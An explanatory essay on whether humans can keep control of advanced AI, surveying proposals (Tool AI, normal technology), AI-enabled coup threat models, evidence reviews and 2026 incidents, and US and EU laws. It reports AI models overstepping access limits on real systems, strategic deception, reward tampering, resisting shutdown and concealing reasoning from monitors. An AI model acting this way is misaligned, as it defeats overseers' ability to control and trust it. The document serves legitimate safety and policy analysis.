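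These precautions would not stop the owner of a Scientist AI from turning it into part of an agent. A short program could query it for the action most likely to achieve some goal, carry out that action, and repeat. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* shows how people might get much of the benefit of very capable AI without agents, but somebody would still have to prevent people from adding such a program.

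Aguirre, a physicist, wants governments to do this. In *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), he describes AGI as the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence at levels that match or exceed the best humans. A self-driving car has autonomy but can only drive, while a chatbot that answers questions on every subject has generality but responds only when prompted. Aguirre thinks people are so effective because they combine all three, and that machines that did the same could replace them altogether.

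He would let companies build "Tool AI", which can be extremely capable as long as it does not combine all three properties at a high level. He expects such tools to transform medicine, science and education, and to be disruptive but governable. Governments would prevent the full combination by capping the computing power that companies use to train and run AI, and by holding developers strictly liable for harm from systems with all three properties. Humanity might later choose to build more independent AI, but only deliberately and once it knew how to do so safely.

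All three properties come in degrees, so regulators would have to decide how much of each is too much. They would also have to judge whole systems, because a company could connect a general model to a planning program and a payment account and create a system with all three properties, even though no single component has them all. Aguirre allows people to combine tools if the result keeps human oversight, so whether a combination is allowed depends on what counts as oversight.

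### Agents in use in 2026

One objection is that companies will build agents anyway because they are more useful than tools. A tool might tell a shopkeeper which supplier to choose, but an agent could also place the order, chase the delivery and pay the bill. The chapter *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* in Aguirre's essay adds that competition will push people to delegate decisions too, until a chief executive's job may shrink to clicking "yes, go ahead".

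Drexler replied that competition gives people little reason to hand over strategic decisions to AI, because an AI adviser can set out several plans with their drawbacks and risks, and a person can choose among them. This seems right when choosing takes an afternoon and carrying out the plan takes a year. It is less convincing in a battle or on a financial market, where an afternoon is far too long. Having a person choose also does not ensure that they understand the options.

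The objection has proved largely correct as a prediction about what companies would build. Early in 2026, *Claude Code, Claude Cowork and Codex #5* quoted an estimate by the analyst Dylan Patel that Anthropic's coding agent was writing 4% of public code changes on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. Patel expected the share to exceed 20% by the end of the year. At about the same time, according to *AI #154*, OpenAI launched a platform for companies to build, deploy and manage agents.

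However, people have not given these agents unlimited responsibility. In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan argued that for now an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, doing high-stakes work, and running without human help. A general coding agent can do high-stakes work if a programmer supervises it, or can run alone if its mistakes would do little harm.

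Narayanan blamed poor reliability. An agent that scores 70% on a test might succeed every time at 70% of the tasks, so a company could use it for those and have people do the rest. Or it might fail unpredictably 30% of the time at every task, so it would complete three tasks in a row only 34% of the time. Tests usually give both agents the same score. His team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

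Narayanan's limit resembles Aguirre's, but Narayanan described what companies could do successfully in mid-2026 and hoped that reliability would improve. Aguirre wants to forbid general, highly capable agents that run alone, even if they work. If reliability does improve, the market will no longer discourage companies from deploying such agents, and only law or restraint could prevent it. The designs of Drexler, Bengio and Aguirre therefore show that people *could* transform the world without general agents, but they are poor forecasts of what companies will do if nobody stops them.

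### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can keep control of AI without avoiding agents or waiting for a technical breakthrough. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, and in his 2026 lecture Narayanan called AI transformative "on the scale of the industrial revolution". They claim that AI will transform the world over decades, as a tool rather than an independent species.

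Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change because a new AI method has to become a product, people have to start using it, and organisations have to restructure around it. When electricity arrived, factory owners replaced the central steam engine with an electric one and gained little. The large gains came about 40 years later, once they had redesigned whole factories around power they could send wherever they needed it. Narayanan and Kapoor saw a similar gap with AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

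Dangerous mistakes slow adoption further. One company's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help predict an illness before a doctor has noticed it.

Slow change can still be very large. *AGI is not a milestone*, a follow-up essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, points out that annual growth in the Industrial Revolution averaged less than 3%. That growth was remarkable because it continued for decades. By that standard, AI could match the Industrial Revolution without approaching Davidson's threshold of 30% a year.

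Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument about control on a distinction between capability and power. Capability is how well an AI can solve the tasks it is given. Power is its ability to change its surroundings, which depends on what people connect it to. If two offices use the same model to prepare bank transfers, but only one gives it the password, the model can move money only in that office. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability may increase indefinitely, but they think people can stop capable AI from becoming powerful. Writers on superintelligence usually assume that it will become powerful and try to give it good intentions.

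*AGI is not a milestone* argues that AI development has no critical point at which people can no longer stay in control. It contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb, whose first explosion was unmistakable and soon changed world politics. A company could announce AGI without anyone being able to confirm it, and the announcement would not change what businesses or governments should do.

They would keep control by means that engineers already use:

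- Developers can give each system access only to what its task requires, and design it so that people can undo its actions.
- Automatic circuit breakers can halt it when it passes a safety limit. Regulators extended such limits in stock trading after the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part.
- Auditors can test it before and during use, and simpler, more reliable AI can watch it for trouble.
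- In a nuclear reactor, where people are too slow, narrow automatic controls can handle the fast parts while people run the plant.

Having a person approve every action is only one way to control AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor think it seldom works. They argue that either the person starts approving actions without checking them, or the company loses business to a competitor with fewer checks. They expect supervising AI and specifying what it should do to make up a growing share of human work.

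They also expect poorly controlled AI to lose money. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety, while the more aggressive Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. But they admit that social media companies did well despite weak attention to safety, partly because it is hard to prove that a news feed caused a particular harm. An active loss of control might resemble a car crash, which people notice and investigate, but a passive loss would probably look more like social media, so their example suggests the market would do much less to prevent it.

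Narayanan and Kapoor think that ordinary testing would catch most of the misaligned AI systems people fear. If a shop robot took "get paperclips as quickly as possible" so literally that it stole them, its owners would switch it off long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and further research could establish whether it is. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave an asteroid a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and later measurements settled the question. Calling a risk speculative in this sense is a good reason to research it, but does not show that it is small.

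### Replies, and the view since 2025

Testing would catch a robot that steals paperclips, but an AI that understood the test might pass it and misbehave later, as Alex does in Cotra's story. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem that developers can address by looking inside the system, using other AI to help detect lies, and protecting power stations and banks in case detection fails. These defences are sensible, but calling deception an engineering problem does not settle the dispute over whether they would work against a very capable system.

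*AI is Not Normal Technology* disputes the inference that humans will keep control of AI because its impact will be gradual. It agrees that the impact may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. A slow start could still be followed by a sudden loss of control.

An AI might also take power that its developers did not intend it to have. OpenAI had not given its research model access to the internet, but the model got some anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that the access was limited and that OpenAI contained the model, as one would hope with several layers of defence. But the case still shows that developers do not fully control how much power an AI has. A very persuasive AI might talk someone into handing over a password, which is why it matters so much whether Narayanan and Kapoor are right to predict that AI will not become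 meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

The American journalist Derek Thompson praised the 2025 essay in May 2026 but asked what would follow if it were wrong. He accepted its account of jobs but was much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Kapoor and Narayanan answered in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They conceded that slow adoption offers no protection against misuse, because an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. They would rely instead on resilience, such as helping hospitals and power grid operators find weaknesses in their systems and screening orders for synthetic DNA. They argued that restricting powerful models would gain only a few months, because freely available models soon catch up.

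This concession also weakens their case about loss of control. Medical trials can delay a cure for ten years, but a power-seeking AI, much like the attacker, would not need to run trials or persuade firms to reorganise. So although slow adoption is good evidence about when AI will transform the economy, it is much weaker evidence about whether a very capable agent could escape from a company's laboratory.

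As AI advanced in 2026, the two kept their framework but stated its limits more openly. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that it holds unless there is a discontinuity, perhaps from AI improving itself. He took that possibility seriously but didn't expect it to change everything at once. Self-improvement might mean only that AI tries many small changes to a model and keeps the ones that work, or it might mean that AI replaces the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers. Narayanan expected near-term gains mainly in things a computer can check, such as speed, and thought AI was nowhere near the greatest human feats of creativity. AI has solved mathematical problems that had defeated people for decades, which counts against his view of its creativity. But a computer can check a proof, so these solutions also partly fit his distinction between checkable and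 creative work.

Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance*, a list of their essays, says that in August they reported early evidence from two case studies that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research. The TasteVal results two months later do not contradict this, because TasteVal's researchers chose the problems. But the results show how quickly AI is taking over the rest of the research work.

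In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation to study what slows AI's effects on society and whether AI might come to improve itself. They still expect AI to transform society only as fast as people and organisations change. But they now say that adapting to advanced AI will take "dramatic institutional change", whereas in 2025 they stressed that staying in control would not require drastic policies. The two statements are compatible, since institutions can be reformed without drastic policies such as banning a model, but staying in control now sounds harder than it did then.

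### Whose control?

All these proposals aim to keep AI under human control, which could mean control by everyone or by a few people. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine what happens if AI obeys orders from a small group that wants to seize power.

People who attempt a coup have always needed many others to take part. Suppose a plot needs 100 officers, and each has a 5% chance of refusing and exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that all 100 go along is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If obedient AI replaces 90 of them, the chance that the remaining 10 all go along is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Real officers watch one another before deciding, so the figures are only an illustration, but they show how well a large group can protect a society even when each member is unlikely to refuse.

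Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways in which AI could remove that protection:

- A head of state or another leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI that is loyal to the leader rather than to the law.
- Someone at an AI company could build in a secret loyalty. The AI would appear to serve an army or a government until the moment came, and might pass the loyalty on to systems that it helped to design.
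- A few people could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

Competition drives gradual disempowerment, so nobody has to plan it. In a coup, someone takes control on purpose, and it could happen quickly. The Safety Report's definition of loss of control would not cover a coup, just as it would not cover a stolen model that obeys the thieves, but nearly everyone outside the coup would have lost control of their future.

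Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about concentrated power, and think that strict limits on who may have advanced AI would make it worse. But they explicitly leave military AI out of their 2025 essay, so its reassurances do not cover the area where a coup would be most dangerous. Aguirre adds that even perfectly obedient AGI could lead to war. Rival countries would see it as a threat whether or not its owners could control it, and might attack before it was finished.

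Among other defences, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend training AI to refuse to help with a coup, having experts search for hidden loyalties, and giving several independent bodies access to the most powerful systems. Training AI to refuse conflicts with the simple idea that AI is under control when it does what people ask. In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, Aguirre notes that ChatGPT will not design poisons even for an OpenAI employee, and treats such refusals as an early, harmless example of AI not doing what people ask. An AI that refused to fire on a crowd would be disobeying in the same way, but most people would want it to refuse. Everyone would be safer if AI obeyed lawful instructions and let people correct it, but would not help anyone escape the law. However, someone has to write those rules, and anyone who could change them alone would have the power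 they were meant to prevent.

### Nyholm on the value of control

In *A new control problem?* (2022), the philosopher Sven Nyholm questions whether people should want complete control over AI. He notes that writers such as Bostrom and Russell tend to assume that more control is better, but that while self-control is usually good, complete control over another person is not.

Control over AI could be good or bad. If a person uses an AI system almost as a part of their own mind, controlling it might be a kind of self-control, and so a good thing. But Nyholm argues that the more a robot looks and behaves like a person, the more troubling it is to want to control it fully, even if it feels nothing, because the relationship represents something bad. For example, an owner who enjoyed ordering a lifelike robot servant around would be acting out the role of a slave owner.

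The symbolic objection is a weak reason to give up control of a system that might kill people. It would be much stronger if AI had interests of its own, because complete control might then wrong the AI itself. Drexler's translation services largely avoid the objection, since there is little reason to make them resemble people. It applies more to agents that companies choose to give names, voices and personalities.

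## How strong is the evidence that control could be lost?

By December 2026, the evidence on whether people can keep control of AI included laboratory studies, incidents on real computer systems, assessments of companies' models, and the opinions of people who build AI. It included no known loss of control as the 2026 Safety Report defines it. Anyone estimating the risk therefore has to judge how much can be learned about a far larger failure from smaller ones.

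### Capability, propensity and opportunity

The Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues sets out three conditions for an active loss of control: capability, propensity and opportunity. An AI system would have to be able to undermine human control, tend to use that ability, and be deployed in a setting where it could.

An AI's relevant capabilities include planning over long periods, deceiving people, recognising tests, persuading others to help, and continuing to run when people try to stop it. The relevant features of its environment are how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. An agent that manages a cloud company's servers scores far higher on all three than a chatbot that answers questions about train times.

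In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that AI systems lacked the abilities needed to cause a loss of control. Agents lost track of their progress on longer tasks and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. When models behaved deceptively in experiments, they usually failed in basic ways or were caught by researchers. To cause a loss of control, a system would have to use several of the necessary abilities together, for a long time, in the real world.

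The most outdated finding is that long-term autonomous operation was "not yet feasible". Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour. In June, METR (2026) reported that agents could recreate complex programs without seeing the original code, including some that would take people weeks. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the first covers only tasks that agents complete reliably. An agent recreating a program can also check its work against the original program, while an AI trying to escape human control would have nothing similar to check against. Even with these caveats, an inability to work alone for long is no longer a general reason to think human control is safe.

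Other findings from February have held up better. Bengio and colleagues reported that models could not reliably complete key steps in copying themselves to new computers and continuing to run. Their charted results come from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, which were already old by then, so this finding is out of date rather than refuted. Their claim that dangerous behaviour appeared mainly in laboratories needs more revision, because several models have since affected real organisations.

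### Eight properties in nineteen studies

In October 2026, Uuk and colleagues published a detailed assessment of the quality of the experimental evidence. They identified eight properties that writers on power-seeking AI treat as necessary for a loss of control, and selected 19 studies that tested for them. Some studies tested for more than one property, so there were 25 combinations of study and property to rate.

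They rated each combination on three kinds of validity, which a driving test can illustrate. A test has *construct validity* if it measures driving ability rather than, say, memory of the route. It has *content validity* if it covers the whole skill, including parking and motorway driving. It has *external validity* if people who pass go on to drive well in real traffic.

Three members of the team independently gave each combination a rating of "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient" for each kind of validity, and the majority view prevailed. Fixed rules then turned the ratings into verdicts:

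1. If a study is insufficient in any respect, its evidence is *speculative*.
2. If it is reasonable in at least two respects and insufficient in none, its evidence makes the property *highly plausible* or *highly implausible*, depending on what it found.
3. In the remaining cases, the property is *weakly plausible* or *weakly implausible*.
4. The verdict on a property follows its best evidence if most of the evidence points the same way. If studies conflict in roughly equal numbers, the verdict is speculative.

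Uuk and colleagues also worked out what stricter and more lenient raters might have concluded.

| Property | Meaning | Studies for / against | Verdict | Stricter to more lenient rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Planning and acting without help | 3 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Making and maintaining copies of itself | 1 / 1 | Speculative | Speculative to weakly plausible |
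| Goal misgeneralisation | Learning a goal that fits only the training situations | 1 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Changing people's minds | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting badly specified rewards | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Resisting shutdown | 2 / 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
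| Situational awareness | Knowing and using facts about itself and its circumstances | 3 / 3 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible to weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | Causing false beliefs to achieve something | 6 / 1 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible to highly plausible |

The evidence for loss of control has been summarised as "weakly plausible". This describes the strength of the evidence, not the probability that control will be lost. Suppose an engineer has only a blurred photograph of a bridge, with a dark line across one support. The photograph is weak evidence of a crack, and the engineer can infer little from it about whether the bridge will fall. The line might be a shadow, or the support might be about to give way.

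The main weakness was external validity, on which none of the 25 combinations earned a "reasonable" rating. In the experiments on self-preservation, for example, researchers put models in artificial crises. In one, a harmful act was the only way for the model to keep pursuing its goal, so the model might have been solving the problem in front of it or playing a role. In the other, the behaviour became much rarer when researchers removed explicit information about the threat to the model's values. One study of reward hacking is harder to dismiss. Models that had learned to exploit simple flaws sometimes went on to tamper with their own rewards, which nobody had trained them to do. This happened in fewer than 1% of cases, but further training did not eliminate it.

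Strategic deception has the broadest support, and the verdict on it holds even when the evidence is rated strictly. In most of the studies, however, researchers prompted or strongly guided the model towards deception. Uuk and colleagues cite Summerfield and colleagues, who warn that researchers may be reading human-like strategy into AI, as some scientists in the 1970s read human-like language into the signs that apes made.

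Situational awareness is one of the two exceptions to the general verdict. The strongest study in the collection, by Phuong and colleagues, found that models failed at tasks requiring it. Other studies did find situational awareness, but they could not rule out that the models had memorised public tests. The Safety Report, however, noted that by February 2026 models regularly recognised tests. The two assessments differ partly because they cover different models and partly because the term covers several abilities. A model can recognise a test without knowing much about its own inner workings. Recognising tests is probably the more important ability for loss of control, and the later evidence for it is stronger.

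For autonomous replication, the other exception, one study found evidence for the property and one against, so it was rated speculative under the rules. The two studies only partly conflicted. One looked at a few integrated scenarios, the other tested many of the separate skills that replication would need, and neither showed a model overcoming a realistic series of obstacles without human help. Situational awareness could arguably have been rated speculative too, since that rating applies when studies conflict in roughly equal numbers, and three studies found evidence for it and three against.

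The overall verdict also depends on how the properties combine. If all eight were necessary, loss of control could be no more plausible than the least plausible of them, which for these models was situational awareness. But some look more like alternatives, since an AI might acquire a bad goal through either reward hacking or goal misgeneralisation. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a validated model of how the properties combine, and they do not calculate a combined score.

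The ratings involved a good deal of judgement. All three raters agreed on 60% of the 75 scores, and two of the three agreed on almost all the rest. But nearly four in five individual ratings were "proceed with caution", so the raters would often have agreed by chance. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure that corrects for this, was 0.24, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Uuk and colleagues argue that such lopsided ratings lower kappa, and that a measure designed for them gives 0.67.

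A greater limitation is that the studies cover models only up to mid-2025, before most of the progress in agents that makes the question pressing. Uuk and colleagues also chose influential studies, which probably favours striking positive results. They looked mainly at what models can do rather than what they tend to do, and left out passive loss of control. The evidence that people over-rely on AI comes from separate research.

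The most realistic test of whether an AI could spread beyond human control would be to let it try, which no responsible researcher would do. Even with better experiments, researchers may therefore be able to safely obtain only weak evidence about the most dangerous abilities.

### Incidents on real systems

More realistic evidence involving several models emerged by accident in 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of cybersecurity skills. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

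The company first searched about 141,000 records of its models' work and found three of the incidents. That search missed some records, and in August staff found a fourth incident, which dated from January. They then searched roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had a worse result when it gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. It had deliberately left internet access on, as was then its standard practice. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports 19 such actions, two of them involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, across the institute's tests of Anthropic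 and OpenAI models.

Nine runs in 43 is 21%, while four incidents in 481 million records is fewer than one in 100 million. The rates differ so much largely because few of the 481 million records gave a model the opportunity to misbehave in this way. Anthropic's first scan flagged only 9.2 million of them for possible signs of internet access, and most of those were not hacking exercises. Neither rate predicts how often a model would misbehave in ordinary use, especially as both sets of tests ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that accompany released models. But together they show that the low overall rate is only partly reassuring, because it might rise sharply if companies gave agents more access.

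The incidents are less clear evidence about the models' propensities. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays the critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic had told Congress in a letter that its incidents were best understood as a result of the configuration error, not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later retreated from the letter, and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled it better. The error explains how Claude reached real systems, and Claude's instructions gave it some reason to believe those systems were simulated. That excuse is weaker in the British tests, where the testers had intended the model to have internet access.

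The incidents involved real systems and affected real people, so they have the external validity that the laboratory studies lack. Their construct validity is poorer because a model may overstep its limits only to complete its task, as with the OpenAI research model that reached the internet in September. Such behaviour could still be dangerous in a more capable system.

In the July 2026 Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues say that behaviour that undermines control is already a major challenge to safety testing in practice, and an early warning of loss of control. They add that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety tests, so people may struggle to check whether the oversight is working.

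### METR's reviews of the risk

Outsiders have begun to assess the models that companies use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on "rogue deployments", in which AI agents inside a company operate outside its control. According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a machine-made summary, the main finding was that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments but could not have made them very robust. Means, motive and opportunity correspond closely to the Safety Report's three conditions. On this account, all three were already present to some degree, and people remained safe because the agents could not have resisted a serious attempt to stop them.

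Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about its own models in August. Its *Risk Report* (2026) states that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harmful things without detection. It also states that known misalignment is unlikely to cause much harm, and that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely. If such misalignment did exist, however, the company considered it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. According to a blogger's reading, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating for this kind of risk from "very low" to "low".

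Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on the company's safeguards or on its success in training models to behave well. But they considered the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

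This review was fairly brief and based only on the internal version of the company's document. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but did not use it or redact anything, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's review. Their criticism makes it unlikely that they were simply being polite, but they could not check much of the underlying evidence themselves.

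METR had much greater access for its November review, which covered the risks of AI that automates AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### When safety depends on limited ability

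METR's agreement that the risk was low is good news about the models of July 2026, but it offers much less comfort about their successors. Two invented companies show why. Both start with the same risk of losing control, for different reasons. Company A's model is probably too weak to cause a disaster, while Company B's model may be strong enough but is very unlikely to try. The risk is the product of three probabilities, each of which assumes that the conditions before it are met:

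risk = P(capable enough) × P(inclined to use the capability) × P(has the opportunity)

| | Capable enough | Inclined | Has the opportunity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A, weak model | 1% | 50% | 50% | 0.25% |
| Company B, well-behaved model | 50% | 1% | 50% | 0.25% |
| Company A, after capability grows | 90% | 50% | 50% | 22.5% |
| Company B, after capability grows | 90% | 1% | 50% | 0.45% |

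Greater capability multiplies Company A's risk by 90 but Company B's by less than two. An assessment that reported only the overall risk would not have shown this difference.

One advantage of relying on limited capability is that nobody has to trust an AI's motives, which are much harder to test than its skills. But a company that relies on its models being weak is also spending billions of dollars to make them more capable, and it has to show that each new model is still weak enough.

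Growing capability could also increase the other two conditions, opportunity and inclination. Companies give more capable agents more access, which increases their opportunity. Bengio and colleagues cite early evidence in the Safety Report that more capable systems are more likely to exploit mistakes in how people reward them, so inclination may grow too. A model that recognises tests could also make itself look weaker or better behaved than it is. Anthropic lists several such possibilities as limitations of its assessment, including that relevant abilities might change suddenly as models get larger.

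To remain safe in the long run, companies would have to rely on something more durable than their models' limited capability, such as good evidence about the models' goals or restraints that work even against capable models. Jurkovic and colleagues did not find either strong enough to be the main reason for calling the risk low.

### What employees think of unreleased models

Published assessments lag behind the models companies have in their laboratories. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic was heavily using a model internally that was somewhat better than any it had released. By November, the gap seemed to have widened.

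In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. The article draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said the models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

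The sources give two technical reasons for concern. Training by trial and error makes models more capable, but it also makes bad behaviour more likely, because models get better at earning rewards in ways their developers did not intend. That behaviour can also be harder to notice, because developers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch problems, and the most advanced models sometimes conceal that reasoning or give a misleading version of it.

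An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the hardest safety work was still ahead, and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. In Mills's account, neither spokesperson denied that the models are hard to control.

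This evidence is valuable because the sources know about models that no published study covers, but it is hard to weigh. "Many" employees could be a small share of the thousands who work at these companies, and worried people have more reason to talk to a journalist. A model can also be unsafe to release because criminals would misuse it, which is a different problem from the model escaping control. The reported failures to contain models in tests are directly relevant to loss of control, but outsiders cannot tell how serious they were.

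Fortune (2026) quotes a similar account from Marks, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic. Marks said that more senior employees are more concerned, and that researchers have no reliable way to align AI, only methods that "nudge" it towards better behaviour. If concern does rise with seniority, the worry probably does not come mainly from people who know little about the models. But Marks was describing colleagues' opinions from memory, and senior staff may also have thought about the danger for longest.

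### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys reach far more people than a journalist can, although most respondents have not seen unreleased models. Katja Grace and colleagues conducted the best-known survey in late 2023 and received answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They published the results in 2024 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

The dates depended heavily on the wording. The combined forecast gave even odds that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, but when the question was about every *occupation*, the date moved to 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two events should happen at nearly the same time, yet the forecasts put them 69 years apart. Perhaps people who picture a whole job think of parts of it that they overlook when they picture a list of tasks.

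The wording also changed the estimates of risk:

| What the question asked about | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Future advances in AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing the same outcome | 10% |

Inability to control AI is only one way in which AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways combined. The group's answers contradict this, probably because naming a cause makes an outcome easier to imagine. Individuals were not necessarily inconsistent, because different respondents answered the different versions of the question. People also like round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%.

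These answers are better evidence that many researchers take the risk seriously than that the risk is 5% or 10%. In the Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues attribute experts' disagreement to different expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave, and where people will use it. Events since 2023 have changed expectations about what AI will be able to do the most. Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers before AI agents could do a day's work alone and before any of the incidents of 2026.

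## Where do laws, governments and AI companies draw the line?

Lawmakers and companies have to write rules while experts still disagree about the risk, and every rule must specify what triggers a duty. The trigger can be an effect on the world (such as deaths or damage), a model's ability, or an actual failure of control. Most rules also have a test for whom they cover, usually based on the size of the model or the company.

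### Laws already passed

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. Companies that sign the EU Code of Practice must then assess four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Code defines loss of control by whether people can still direct, modify or shut down a model, but signatories must sort the risk into tiers based on the model's capabilities. They may also use its propensities or other measures. At least one tier must be one the model has not reached, so that the company decides in advance what would count as a more serious risk.

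The Code's reporting rules depend more on things going wrong. For example, a signatory has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of the company's systems. The Code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, including publishing a safety framework. The framework must address catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious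 crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. Four kinds of event qualify:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or removes them without permission, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
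- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The law does not define loss of control, but this matters less than it might because the third item applies only if somebody has been hurt. Only the last item covers a failure of control that has harmed nobody, and it requires deception.

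On the public facts, it is doubtful that OpenAI would have had to report the escape of its research model in September 2026. Nobody is known to have been injured, and a model can get past a restriction without deceiving anyone. The same doubt applies to the Claude models that broke into other organisations' systems during tests. California's list would therefore cover a model that lied to its monitors and did no damage, but it could miss one that openly got past a poorly secured restriction. Legislators had a reason to write it this way, since a duty to report every overstepped limit would send the state too many reports about minor faults.

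New York's legislature first set a lower threshold than California's. The version of its RAISE Act that passed in June 2025 counted a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" as a safety incident if it gave demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm, even without deception or injury. Later amendments brought the act much closer to California's wording. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation.

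Illinois's SB 315, a similar law that takes effect at the same time, requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, which neither of the others does. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law with this requirement. The audits follow a schedule, so they do not depend on a company recognising an incident or choosing to call it one.

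### Federal proposals and the White House accord

Congress has not passed a comparable law. The newsletter Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* describes three proposals before Congress in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

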